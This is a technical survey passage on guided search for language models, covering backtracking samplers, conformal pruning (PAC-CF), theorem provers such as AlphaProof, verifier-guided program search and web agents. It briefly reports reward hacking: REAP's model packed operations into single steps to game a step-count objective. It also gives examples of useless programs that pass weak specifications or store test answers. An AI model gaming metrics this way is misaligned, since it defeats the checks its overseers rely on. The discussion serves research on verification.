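The most informative experiment uses balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings with mostly square brackets, then had it complete an unusual beginning that had only round ones. They drew 3,000 completions with each method, using a trained evaluator and no checker.

| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Steps per answer |
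|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 4 tokens at each step | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Best of 8 tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Keeping the best of eight tokens was slightly more accurate than VGB, but it found 18 different correct answers, compared with 137 for VGB. VGB is therefore most useful when the user wants both accuracy and variety. If a checker is available, repeating step-by-step sampling until it succeeds would take about 29 steps per correct answer, far fewer than VGB.

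A further test on 12 such beginnings used the true reward and measured how closely the positions of opening brackets matched the target. VGB had a smaller error than step-by-step sampling on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. It needed 416 steps on average, while repeated sampling from the model, a method with no systematic error, needed 604. The version with momentum did only about as well as step-by-step sampling.

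Another task reproduced the problem of late scores. The model wrote blocks of four or five bits. In a correct answer, the bits before the last one in each block had to contain an even number of ones, and the last bit showed whether they did. Neural networks are slow to learn this rule, so for much of its training the evaluator detected a mistake only one step later. Step-by-step sampling then has about a 50% chance of a mistake in every block, or one chance in 1,024 of getting through ten blocks. VGB found correct answers in less computing time, and its advantage grew as the answers got longer. The scores did not satisfy either theorem's assumption, so VGB can work even when the proofs don't apply.

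Two tasks used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 70 compared with 92, and was about equal on two other measures. In the second, the model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 ordinary attempts. The usual method blocks any token that contains an "e", and in one example this forced the model to write "hamburgars". VGB could go back and choose a different word, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent than those from the usual method over a broad range of settings.

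None of these answers was longer than 50 steps or required an extended argument or actions in an environment. In the Python task, VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the evaluator used the model's internal representation of only the latest token instead of an average over all tokens so far.

### Later work on backtracking and parallel sampling

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends VGB to models that fill in hidden tokens in any order, where backtracking means hiding a token again. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies a different goal, reaching a correct answer in the fewest expected steps. If the search knows exactly how many steps each partial answer still needs on average, the best strategy is to keep sampling next steps from the best partial answer so far and move on only when one of them is better. On a path of n steps with a 50%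 chance of a dead end at each, this takes 2n steps on average, while independent attempts need about $2^n$ tries.

Azarmehr and colleagues' result on errors is less favorable than VGB's. They proved that if an adversary can shift each estimate of the remaining steps by a small percentage, no efficient algorithm is possible in general. Independent random noise is manageable, because the search can average repeated estimates. On the Game of 24, a more robust variant solved 81% of the puzzles in the best of two runs, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, and used 20% fewer tokens.

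Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, obtained a stronger guarantee from a method without backtracking. *Sequential Monte Carlo* extends N partial answers in parallel. After each step it weights every answer by the ratio of its new score to its old one, then draws N answers in proportion to these weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear. The total variation distance from the target is at most

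$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}\,(1+C_{\chi^2})}{N}},$$

where $C_{\chi^2}$ measures how far the distribution implied by the scores is from the target at any length. This measure does count positive scores on dead ends, so it avoids the gap in VGB's second theorem. With enough parallel hardware, the method takes time proportional to H, while VGB needs at least order H² moves one after another.

The bound still requires far more parallel answers than is practical. With 20 steps, $C_{\text{act}}=2$ and a perfect evaluator, it requires 80,000 for an error of 0.1. Golowich and colleagues used 32 on the mathematics problems of MATH500, where the method beat best-of-32 on most problems. In a controlled task whose target was the same model with a different prompt, a better evaluator reduced the distance from the target, as the theorem predicts. On the mathematics problems, however, evaluators further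 from the true values often led to higher accuracy. Distance from the target distribution therefore does not reliably predict how many problems a search will solve.

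## PAC-CF: pruning with a measured margin for error

VGB can backtrack and choose again after a misleading score, but a search that prunes usually cannot return to a branch it has dropped. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pruning rule with a margin for error. The method uses tasks with known solutions to measure how far a good candidate's score can fall behind the best score. On new tasks, the search drops only candidates that are further behind than that. Earlier versions of the paper called the method PAC-MCTS.

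### Sixteen scores per candidate

The travelling-salesman study by Qian and colleagues shows why pruning needs such a margin. The task is to find the shortest round trip through 50 cities. The researchers computed the optimal tour for each of 24 random maps and picked several points along it. At each point, the language model Ministral-3-14B scored eight candidates for the next city (the *frontier*), 16 times each. A *conflict frontier* is one where the optimal tour does not continue to the nearest city. The table shows how often pruning by the average score removed the optimal next city.

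| Candidates kept | Ordinary frontiers | Conflict frontiers | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 52.1% | 64.4% | 50% |
| 6 of 8 | 24.0% | 39.1% | 25% |

The evaluator ranked cities no better than random on ordinary frontiers and worse than random on conflict frontiers. Averaging 16 scores instead of using one reduced noise, and on conflict frontiers the optimal city's average distance from the top score fell from 20.5 to 12.3 points. But its average rank stayed at 5.11 out of 8, so pruning to a fixed number of candidates removed it about as often as before. Pruning errors also accumulate along a tour. The optimal tour survived all the conflict frontiers on none of the 24 maps when four candidates were kept, and on one map when six were kept.

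### How large a gap a deletion needs

Qian and colleagues model this kind of error as a bounded bias. No matter how many times the evaluator scores a candidate, the average score may settle up to L away from the candidate's true value. As in the 2ε argument about wrong choices, these errors can shrink a true gap of Δ between two candidates to an observed gap of Δ − 2L, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if Δ > 2L.

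No method can reliably rank candidates whose true values differ by less than that gap. With L = 0.1, candidates worth 0.60 and 0.50 can both average 0.55, and they could produce the same scores if their true values were swapped.

A safe deletion requires more, because the search sees the scores and not the true gap. Average scores of 0.60 and 0.50 can come from true values of 0.70 and 0.40, but also from 0.50 and 0.60, in which case deleting the second candidate would be a mistake. To rule that out, the observed gap has to exceed 2L. Since bias can shrink the observed gap to Δ − 2L, a deletion is certain to be possible only if

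$$\Delta-2L>2L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Delta>4L.$$

The condition amounts to comparing confidence intervals. Each interval extends L to either side of a candidate's average score, and the search deletes a candidate when its interval lies entirely below another's. The table shows the worst case for L = 0.1 after unlimited scoring.

| True values | Average scores | Intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
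| 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.40–0.60 and 0.45–0.65 | Wrong order |
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.50–0.70 and 0.40–0.60 | Right order, no deletion |
| 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.60–0.80 and 0.30–0.50 | Deletion |

With n scores per candidate, random noise widens each interval by u(n) on each side, and the condition becomes 4u(n) < Δ − 4L. For three candidates, a gap of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, Qian and colleagues' formula requires about 580 scores per candidate. They also simulated 20 candidates with 5,000 scores each, a gap of 1 and the worst possible biases. The rule never deleted the best candidate, and it deleted every inferior one at L = 0.23, 56% at L = 0.24 and none at L = 0.25.

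This theory is hard to apply to a real evaluator because L has to cover its worst error on any candidate. Qian and colleagues give an example from the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8:

| Step | Numbers left | Average score | Can still reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes, as 4 × (7 − 1) |

Keeping the top two would remove the only solution. A dead end has a true value of 0, so a score of 82 out of 100 means L is at least 0.82. No gap on a 0-to-1 scale can exceed four times that, so this theory could never guarantee a deletion. PAC-CF therefore directly measures how large a score gap the search has to tolerate, instead of estimating L.

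### Conformal calibration

The method for choosing that gap is *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to set a threshold that a new case has a known chance of exceeding. Suppose we know, for each of 19 solved tasks, the smallest margin that would have kept a solution available, and a twentieth task arrives. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines cases as *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely. If the 20 tasks are exchangeable, the new task's margin is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it is larger than all 19 others is therefore at most one in 20, so a threshold equal to the largest of the 19 margins is enough for the new task with probability at least 95%.

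For n solved tasks and a target probability Q, the threshold is the k-th smallest margin, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)\,Q\rceil .$$

By the same argument, the kth smallest margin is large enough for a new task with probability at least k/(n+1). PAC-CF uses n = 60 and Q = 0.95, so it takes the 58th smallest margin, and the probability is at least 58/61, or 95.1%. With fewer than 19 tasks, k would be larger than n, and no finite threshold would reach 95%.

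This argument holds regardless of the evaluator's quality. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that bad scores leave the guarantee valid but can make the result useless. In pruning, a bad evaluator leads to a threshold so large that the search drops almost nothing.

### From solved tasks to a threshold

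PAC-CF applies this to an existing search as follows.

1. Run the original search on a calibration task without the new pruning rule. Score each candidate four times and take the average.
2. Afterwards, use a checker to mark the valid candidates, meaning those that can still lead to a correct solution.
3. At every frontier with at least one valid candidate, subtract the highest score of any valid candidate from the highest score overall.
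4. Record the largest of these gaps as the task's margin.
5. Once 60 tasks have produced a margin, take the 58th smallest as the threshold τ and freeze it.
6. On new tasks, drop every candidate that scores more than τ below the best one at its frontier. The original search handles the rest as usual.

The fourth step makes the guarantee apply to a whole task. A threshold that kept a valid candidate at 95% of individual frontiers would keep one at all of ten independent frontiers only 60% of the time.

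In the Game of 24 example, the best valid candidate scores 76, which is 6 points below the top score of 82, so PAC-CF keeps it if τ is at least 6. The thresholds for this game were between 20 and 50 points, depending on the search algorithm. PAC-CF would therefore keep all three candidates, which preserves the solution but saves no computing time at this frontier.

### What the guarantee covers

Let C(x) be the margin for task x. The guarantee is

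$$P\big(C(x_{\text{new}})\le\tau \;\big|\; \text{the original search meets a valid candidate}\big)\;\ge\;0.95 .$$

On a new task where the original search would meet at least one valid candidate, the threshold has at least a 95% probability of keeping a valid candidate at every frontier where the original search would have had one.

The condition excludes tasks on which the proposal model never generates a valid step. In the Game of 24 test, Levin tree search found a valid candidate on 80 of 100 tasks, so the guarantee does not apply to the other 20.

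New tasks also have to be exchangeable with the calibration tasks, and the search algorithm and evaluator have to stay the same. For UCT on the Game of 24, the threshold was 30 with the main model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the evaluator and 85 with Ministral-3-14B. A developer who switched from DeepSeek to Ministral but kept the threshold at 30 would prune far too much.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the exact distribution of the true probability for a single set, which is Beta(58, 3) with 60 tasks and no ties. The true probability for a given threshold therefore has a 42% chance of being below 95% and a 5% chance of being below 90%. Qian and colleagues set 15 thresholds, one for each combination of five search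 algorithms and three kinds of task, so the true probability for one of them could easily be below 90%.

A more basic limit is that the guarantee applies only to the path of the original search. Once PAC-CF prunes a candidate, the search spends its budget elsewhere and may reach frontiers that the original search would not have reached. In the Game of 24, a candidate counts as valid if 24 is still reachable from it, whether or not the original search explored that route. PAC-CF can therefore prune the branch where the original search found its solution and keep another valid branch that the search never explored.

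Even on the original path, the agent can still fail after a valid candidate survives pruning, because the search must choose that candidate, continue correctly and finish within its budget. The guarantee therefore gives no lower bound on the agent's success rate.

Qian and colleagues measured how often valid candidates survived pruning. When they applied the thresholds to recorded runs of the original search on the Game of 24, a valid candidate survived throughout in 97 of 100 tasks for UCT, 93 of 97 for ToolChain* (a best-first search similar to A*), and 75 of 80 for Levin tree search. The Levin tree search result, 93.8%, is within chance variation of a true rate of 95%. In runs with pruning switched on and a budget of 100 requests, valid candidates survived in 97.5% of cases on the Game of 24 and 99.8% on block-stacking.

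In the same recorded runs, a low score was a poor sign that a candidate was invalid for some of the algorithms. For Levin tree search, the threshold removed 4.6% of all candidates but 7.3% of the valid ones. For ToolChain*, it removed 12.9% of all candidates and 12.3% of the valid ones, about what random deletion would produce. Conformal calibration limited how often the search lost every valid candidate, but it could not make the scores informative.

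### Results across tasks and budgets

The main experiment covered 100 Game of 24 problems, 99 block-stacking problems from Blocksworld and 99 tool-use tasks from the GTA collection. The five search algorithms were UCT, ToolChain*, LATS, Levin tree search and ToolTree, a form of MCTS that already prunes to a fixed number of candidates. PAC-CF replaced ToolTree's pruning step and added pruning to the other four. The table shows the change in score relative to the original search, averaged over the five algorithms. The score is the success rate, except on GTA, where it measures how well the agent's tools, arguments and plan match a reference. Token savings cover only the tasks that both versions finished within the budget.

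| Tasks | Requests allowed | Change in score, points (95% interval) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 100 | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.6) | 11.4% |
| Game of 24 | 200 | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.4) | 12.8% |
| Game of 24 | 300 | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.4) | 13.1% |
| Game of 24 | 500 | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.6) | 13.4% |
| Blocksworld | 100 | +3.0 (1.4 to 4.9) | 2.4% |
| Blocksworld | 200 | +2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) | 5.6% |
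| Blocksworld | 300 | +1.4 (−0.2 to 3.0) | 6.1% |
| Blocksworld | 500 | +1.2 (−0.6 to 3.2) | 6.5% |
| GTA | 100 | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.2) | 9.9% |
| GTA | 200 | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.2) | 10.9% |
| GTA | 300 | +1.3 (0.4 to 2.3) | 12.4% |
| GTA | 500 | +1.2 (0.3 to 2.2) | 12.9% |
| All three | 100 | +1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) | 7.9% |
| All three | 200 | +0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) | 9.8% |
| All three | 300 | +0.4 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 10.5% |
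| All three | 500 | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) | 10.9% |

The improvement, averaged over all three kinds of task, was statistically significant at 100 and 200 requests but not at 300 or 500. On the Game of 24, PAC-CF made results significantly worse at the two larger budgets. This fits the bound of Guo and colleagues, in which pruning helps most at small budgets. The token savings were more consistent, at 7 to 10% over all tasks, including those that used up their budget.

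Most of the improvement came from ToolTree, which gained 4.4 points on average (1.4 to 7.4). The other four algorithms changed by an average of +0.3 points at 100 requests and −0.9 at 500. PAC-CF therefore helped more when it replaced a fixed cutoff than when it was added to a search without one.

ToolTree sometimes improved without keeping more candidates. On Blocksworld its threshold was 0, so it kept only candidates tied for the top score, yet its success rate rose by 9 points and its search tree shrank by 32%. In at least 58 of the 60 calibration tasks, every frontier that contained a valid candidate had one with the top score, alone or tied, so the search could safely focus on the top-scoring candidates. On the Game of 24, ToolTree used about half as many tokens but solved three fewer problems out of 100.

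When Qian and colleagues recalibrated with Ministral-3-14B as the evaluator, PAC-CF still saved 7 to 9% of tokens, but the average change in score ranged from +0.1 to −0.6 points. Several thresholds were as high as 85 or 90 out of 100. At a threshold of 90, the search drops a candidate only if it scores below 10 and the best candidate scores above 90.

With this evaluator, lowering the target from 95% to 90% reduced the threshold for ToolChain* on Blocksworld from 90 to 15. The threshold dropped that far because it became the 55th smallest of the 60 calibration tasks' margins instead of the 58th. A threshold based on 60 tasks can thus depend heavily on a few hard ones. At 500 requests on Blocksworld, the 90% target reduced token use by 23% but lowered the success rate by 7.8 points, compared with 0.4 points for the 95% target.

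### Robot planners that ask for help

Conformal prediction can support a guarantee about finishing the task if a person is available to help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model suggests up to four next actions and gives each a probability. If only one action's probability is above a conformal threshold, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. As in PAC-CF, the threshold is set using the worst step of each calibration task, which here is the step where the model gave its lowest probability to a correct action.

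The person's answers keep the robot on the path for which the threshold was calibrated. As long as the correct action is among the options, it is either the only option or the person identifies it, so the robot never reaches a situation that only a wrong action could produce. The probability of completing the task is therefore at least the probability of keeping the correct action at every step, provided that the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out its actions. PAC-CF, by contrast, returns the remaining candidates to a search that may still choose a wrong one.

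Ren and colleagues also allowed for unlucky calibration sets by setting the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of their 400 calibration scenarios. To give the same assurance for a 95% target, PAC-CF would need at least 90 calibration tasks instead of 60, and with exactly 90 it would have to use the largest margin.

In 50 trials with a robot arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo had a target of 75%. It planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed 74%, compared with 41% and 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also notes that a higher target leaves more options and so leads to more questions, and it fine-tunes the language model to reduce the number of options. In PAC-CF, a higher target instead requires more computing time, because a larger threshold leaves more branches to explore.

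## Search whose results are checked by a proof assistant or program verifier

In formal mathematics and some kinds of programming, a checker can verify each finished result, whereas KnowNo relies on a person to settle doubtful steps. *Proof assistants* such as Lean and Coq check mathematical proofs, and *program verifiers* such as Dafny check that a program meets its specification.

### Soundness and completeness

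A search is *sound* if every result it returns meets the specification. It is *complete* if it finds such a result whenever one exists.

The search is sound because it returns only results that the checker accepts, and the checker accepts only results that meet the specification. This holds whatever proposal model, evaluator or selection rule the search uses. A bad evaluator can waste the whole search budget or, if the search prunes, remove the only path to a solution. In both cases the search returns nothing, so the user knows that it failed. If a learned judge decides when to stop, the search can instead return a wrong result without the user knowing.

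The checker must never accept a false result, because even rare mistakes become likely over the many attempts a search makes. If a checker accepts a fraction f of invalid proofs, the chance that it accepts at least one of N independent attempts at an unprovable statement is $1-(1-f)^N$. With f = 0.1%, this is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a failure of this kind. Kripner and Straka connected their theorem prover to Lean through a tool that originally bypassed Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every inference. The prover found 12 false proofs that the tool accepted. An update to the tool stopped this by rechecking the whole unfinished proof after every step. However, the updated tool also rejected valid proofs that split into branches, because each branch still had a gap where the other belonged.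 Kripner and Straka instead check only what each step adds, and they run every finished proof through Lean separately.

Besides a checker, completeness requires a proposal model that gives some probability to every step of at least one solution, a search that keeps returning to every branch, and an unlimited budget. Even then, if a statement has no proof, the search generally cannot establish this and never stops. On a finite budget, what matters in practice is how long the search takes to find a solution. Levin tree search has a bound on this time for a fixed proposal model. The bound assumes that the search recognizes success exactly, which a checker makes possible.

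### How AlphaProof searches

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning from its own searches. A *Nature* article described the method in November 2025.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. A state consists of the *goals* still to prove, each with its assumptions. An action is a *tactic*, a command that proves a goal or replaces it with others. For example, to prove that nm = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, a tactic can split the goal into four cases, according to whether each number is zero, and all four need a proof. The tree therefore has OR nodes, where one successful tactic is enough, and AND nodes, where every goal needs a proof. Goals that share an undecided quantity stay together because their proofs must use the same value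 for it. For example, a proof of 2 ≤ 5 through an intermediate number m has to use the same m in 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5.

AlphaProof's code is not public, but NanoProof follows its search closely, and *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for another open prover. REAP's search works as follows.

1. It goes down the tree with a form of PUCT. At an AND node, it favors the unproved goal that looks hardest, since one unprovable goal is enough to make the tactic above it useless.
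2. At the state it reaches, the network proposes six tactics and estimates how many steps the rest of the proof needs. Lean runs the tactics, and the search discards those that fail.
3. The search passes the estimate back up the tree. An AND node takes the estimate of its hardest goal, so two goals that need 3 and 12 steps count as 12.
4. When a state has had enough visits, the network proposes another batch of tactics there. This is *progressive sampling*, which AlphaProof also uses.
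5. Once the tree contains a complete proof, Lean replays and checks it from the beginning.

Progressive sampling improves coverage by sampling more tactics at states the search visits often. In REAP, a state with $N$ visits gets another batch of six tactics if it has had at most $0.05\,N^{0.6}$ batches so far. The second batch therefore comes after about 150 visits, and in a search of 8,192 simulations the starting state gets up to 12 batches, or 72 tactics. If each sample has a 1% chance of being the right first tactic, six independent samples include it 6% of the time and 72 include it 52% of the time.

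Both open provers also discard a tactic if it leads back to a state already on the path above it. Unlike pruning by score, this cannot remove the only proof, because any proof of the repeated state also proves its first occurrence. In one NanoProof run, this rule discarded 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

### Training, results and compute

For AlphaProof's training, a Gemini model translated about a million problems into Lean. Over several weeks, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of formal statements and learned from the proofs that Lean verified. Mistranslations do limited harm at this stage because AlphaProof can still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement.

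AlphaProof kept training during the contest, generating variations of each problem and training on its proofs of them until it could solve the original. This changes the proposal model's probabilities during the attempt, so a bound that assumes fixed probabilities no longer applies. Soundness still holds because it does not depend on those probabilities.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for others, while contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand.

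Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. In Wieser's (2025) online thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a reader quotes the *Nature* article as explaining that Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one in every case. A wrong candidate could use up search time, but AlphaProof could not prove it correct. Another reader found that one of the published proofs no longer ran, probably because a newer version of Lean had changed a tactic. Lean's rejection of a proof is therefore weaker evidence that the proof is wrong than its acceptance is that the proof is right.

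According to Kripner and Straka, AlphaProof used 100,000 TPU-days to translate problems, 80,000 for its main training and 500 per problem for training at test time. A TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips. They estimate that NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total computation. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of competition and undergraduate mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem.

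Wang and colleagues tested how much the evaluator contributes. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model proved 195 of the 244 MiniF2F test problems with up to 32 searches per problem. When they fixed every value estimate at zero, it still proved 193, with proofs about 6% longer. Cutting the budget from 8,192 simulations per search to 512 reduced the number proved to 188. Reinforcement learning had raised the number from 152 to 195. Since the value estimates made little difference, most of that gain probably came from better proposals.

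### Theorem provers in 2026

Several other recent provers search a tree or graph explicitly. *LEVER* (2026) searches graphs of AND and OR nodes, and BFS-Prover-V2 uses best-first search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) replaces the numerical selection rule with a language model agent, which chooses an unfinished proof and a strategy for a second agent to try.

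Many of the strongest provers do not rely mainly on tree search. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the leading systems as agents that write a full proof and then revise it using Lean's error messages. Seed-Prover, which reasons at length and relies heavily on Lean's feedback, reached 99.6% on MiniF2F. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with small models can match large language models at equal compute.

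All of these systems are equally sound if Lean's kernel checks their final proofs, because the check does not depend on how a proof was found. For the same reason, nobody can tell from a checked proof alone whether tree search found it, so recent AI proofs are not in themselves evidence for tree search.

### VerMCTS: verdicts on unfinished programs

A program verifier can often find errors before a program is finished. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) uses these early checks to guide a search for programs in Dafny and Coq. A partial program scores −1 if the verifier finds an error, +1 if it passes so far, and 0 if the text breaks off where the verifier cannot judge it, such as halfway through a definition.

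1. Select a partial program with a form of UCT.
2. Let the language model add code until the verdict is −1 or +1, or until the addition reaches a length limit.
3. After a −1, discard the new code and record −1 for the partial program it extended.
4. After a +1, add the longer program to the tree with a score of 1, or stop if it is complete.

The language model could continue a program in countless ways, so every node also has a "widen" option, which requests one more alternative. The search picks the option with the highest

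$$p\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}+\text{average score},$$

with c = 3, and with p = 1 for partial programs and 0.1 for widening. Suppose a partial program has 3 passes and 12 failures, and the search has tried widening once. The program has a total of 0.69 and widening has 0.50, so the search continues with the program. After 15 more failures the totals are 0.21 and 0.56, and the search asks for an alternative.

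A score of +1 only means that the verifier has found no error yet. For example, a wrong definition can pass and make a later proof impossible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper bound on the true value. The bound holds because +1 is the maximum value, and −1 is exact if no further code can repair a rejected program.

Two details of the method weaken this claim. The algorithm also returns −1 when it reaches the length limit, even though the program might still succeed. And because a Dafny function can call one defined later in the program, the verifier may reject a beginning that later code would make valid. These problems can delay the search or make it miss a solution, but they can't let through a program that violates the specification.

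Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks in Dafny and six in Coq, using a 34-billion-parameter model from 2023. With 5,000 generated tokens, the average success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than for repeated sampling of whole programs. The rate was about four times as high in Dafny, and repeated sampling never succeeded in Coq. An MCTS that checked only complete programs came second, which suggests that tree search and checking partial programs both helped. Every method failed on one Dafny task and three Coq tasks within the budget. The comparison excludes the verifier's computing time, and the researchers tuned the settings on one of the 15 tasks.

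Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that tree search is most effective on tasks where finished results can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming.

### LLM-Modulo: guarantees from outside the model

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. They consider the models useful sources of ideas and approximate knowledge, but want any guarantee to come from external checkers.

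In the LLM-Modulo framework, which does not need a search tree, a language model proposes a complete plan and a set of critics examines it. "Hard" critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible at its point in the plan. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves. If a hard critic rejects the plan, the language model receives the criticism and tries again. The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. LLM-Modulo is therefore sound if its hard critics are sound, and its completeness depends on whether the language model can generate the right plans.

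With an automatic plan verifier as the critic, the system solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of block-stacking problems with disguised names, because the language model rarely proposed a plausible plan. Even on these problems, every plan the system returned had passed the verifier.

One objection is that classical planning programs already solve such problems, sometimes at a tiny fraction of the cost. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that people should use those programs where they work. They argue for LLM-Modulo because a classical planner needs the whole problem written in a restricted formal language, whereas a language model can propose plans for problems that don't fit such a language. Each critic then checks only the aspect of the plan it covers.

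Later results count against the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models cannot verify solutions. The claim rested partly on experiments in which GPT-4 failed to recognize correct graph colorings, including its own. Since then, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, which combines a trained verifier with repeated refinement of proofs, has exceeded the gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad. The argument about guarantees still holds, however. The evaluator in NVIDIA's olympiad system, for example, unanimously accepted two wrong proofs. Kambhampati and colleagues had acknowledged that a model could learn to verify plans if soundness was not required.

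Hard critics pose a more lasting difficulty because they need a description of the task, including what each action requires and changes. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model draft this description and human experts correct it. If an error remains in the description, a plan can pass every check and still fail in the real world.

### When the specification misses the goal

The tasks in VerMCTS show how easily a specification can leave out part of the goal. To make sure each program is proved to have the right property, Brandfonbrener and colleagues add their own statement of that property, hidden from the language model. A useless program would also satisfy four of these statements.

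| Task | What the added statement requires | Useless program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute factorials | Every result is greater than 0 | Always return 1 |
| Remove additions of 0 from a formula | The formula keeps its value | Return the formula unchanged |
| Remove additions of 0, second version | No additions of 0 remain | Always return the formula "5" |
| Reverse a list | Reversing twice restores the list | Return the list unchanged |

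In the published code for the list task, the second statement contains only a note to fill it in. The property it should express, that the reversed list has the same elements as the original, would not rule out code that returns the list unchanged. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report no case in which a language model took such a shortcut, but a verifier could accept one and still be sound.

Wang and colleagues observed a model exploiting a gap of this kind during training. They trained REAP's model toward proofs with few steps, and it increasingly packed several operations into a single step. The median step grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. The proofs were still valid, but the number of steps was no longer a good measure of the work in a proof.

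In mathematics, the corresponding error is a mistranslated theorem. If a translation includes contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept a proof unrelated to the original problem. MiniF2F contained translation errors that researchers later corrected.

Translation errors can be much more common among proved statements than among all statements. Suppose 5% of translations are wrong in a way that makes the statement easy, so the prover always succeeds on them, and it proves 10% of the correctly translated problems. Out of 1,000 problems, it proves 50 mistranslated ones and 95 correctly translated ones. Lean accepts all 145 proofs, but 34% of them do not solve the intended problem.

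Many programming tasks have only unit tests, which compare a program's results with the expected ones on selected inputs. Unit tests are weaker than a proof because they cover only those inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time. If a search tries ten such programs with independent faults, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. With 1,000 such programs, the search would need 983 tests to keep the chance of accepting any of them below 5%. If the tests are fixed, a program can also pass by storing the expected answers.

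A proof covers every input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. Tests can help reveal that the property is too weak. For each useless program in the table, a single well-chosen example would be enough to show this. For instance, the factorial of 3 should be 6, and the reverse of the list [1, 2] should be [2, 1].

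## Agents that search by acting on websites and code repositories

An agent that searches on a live website has to perform each action to see where it leads, so a wrong guess can place an order or delete a file. A theorem prover, by contrast, can try thousands of wrong tactics without changing anything outside the computer. The web agent also usually lacks an equivalent of the prover's proof checker, so an evaluator has to decide when the agent has reached the goal.

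### Best-first search in a live browser

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of search on WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks built from working copies of online shops, forums and similar websites.

1. Take the page with the highest priority from a list of pages waiting for a score.
2. Go to that page and score it.
3. End the search if the score reaches a threshold or if this was the 20th page scored.
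4. Otherwise, sample 20 next actions from the proposal model and keep the five most frequent. Perform each one and add the resulting page to the list, with the score of the page before it as its priority.
5. When the search ends, follow the path to the highest-scoring page and start a new search there. The agent may take at most five actions in total.

The evaluator was GPT-4o, which saw screenshots of the path so far and judged each page a success (1), a failure that might still be on the right track (0.5) or a failure (0). Each page's score was the average of 20 such judgments. For example, 6 judgments of success, 10 of "on track" and 4 of failure give a score of 0.55.

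The table shows success rates on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks and all 812 WebArena tasks.

| Benchmark | Proposal model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |
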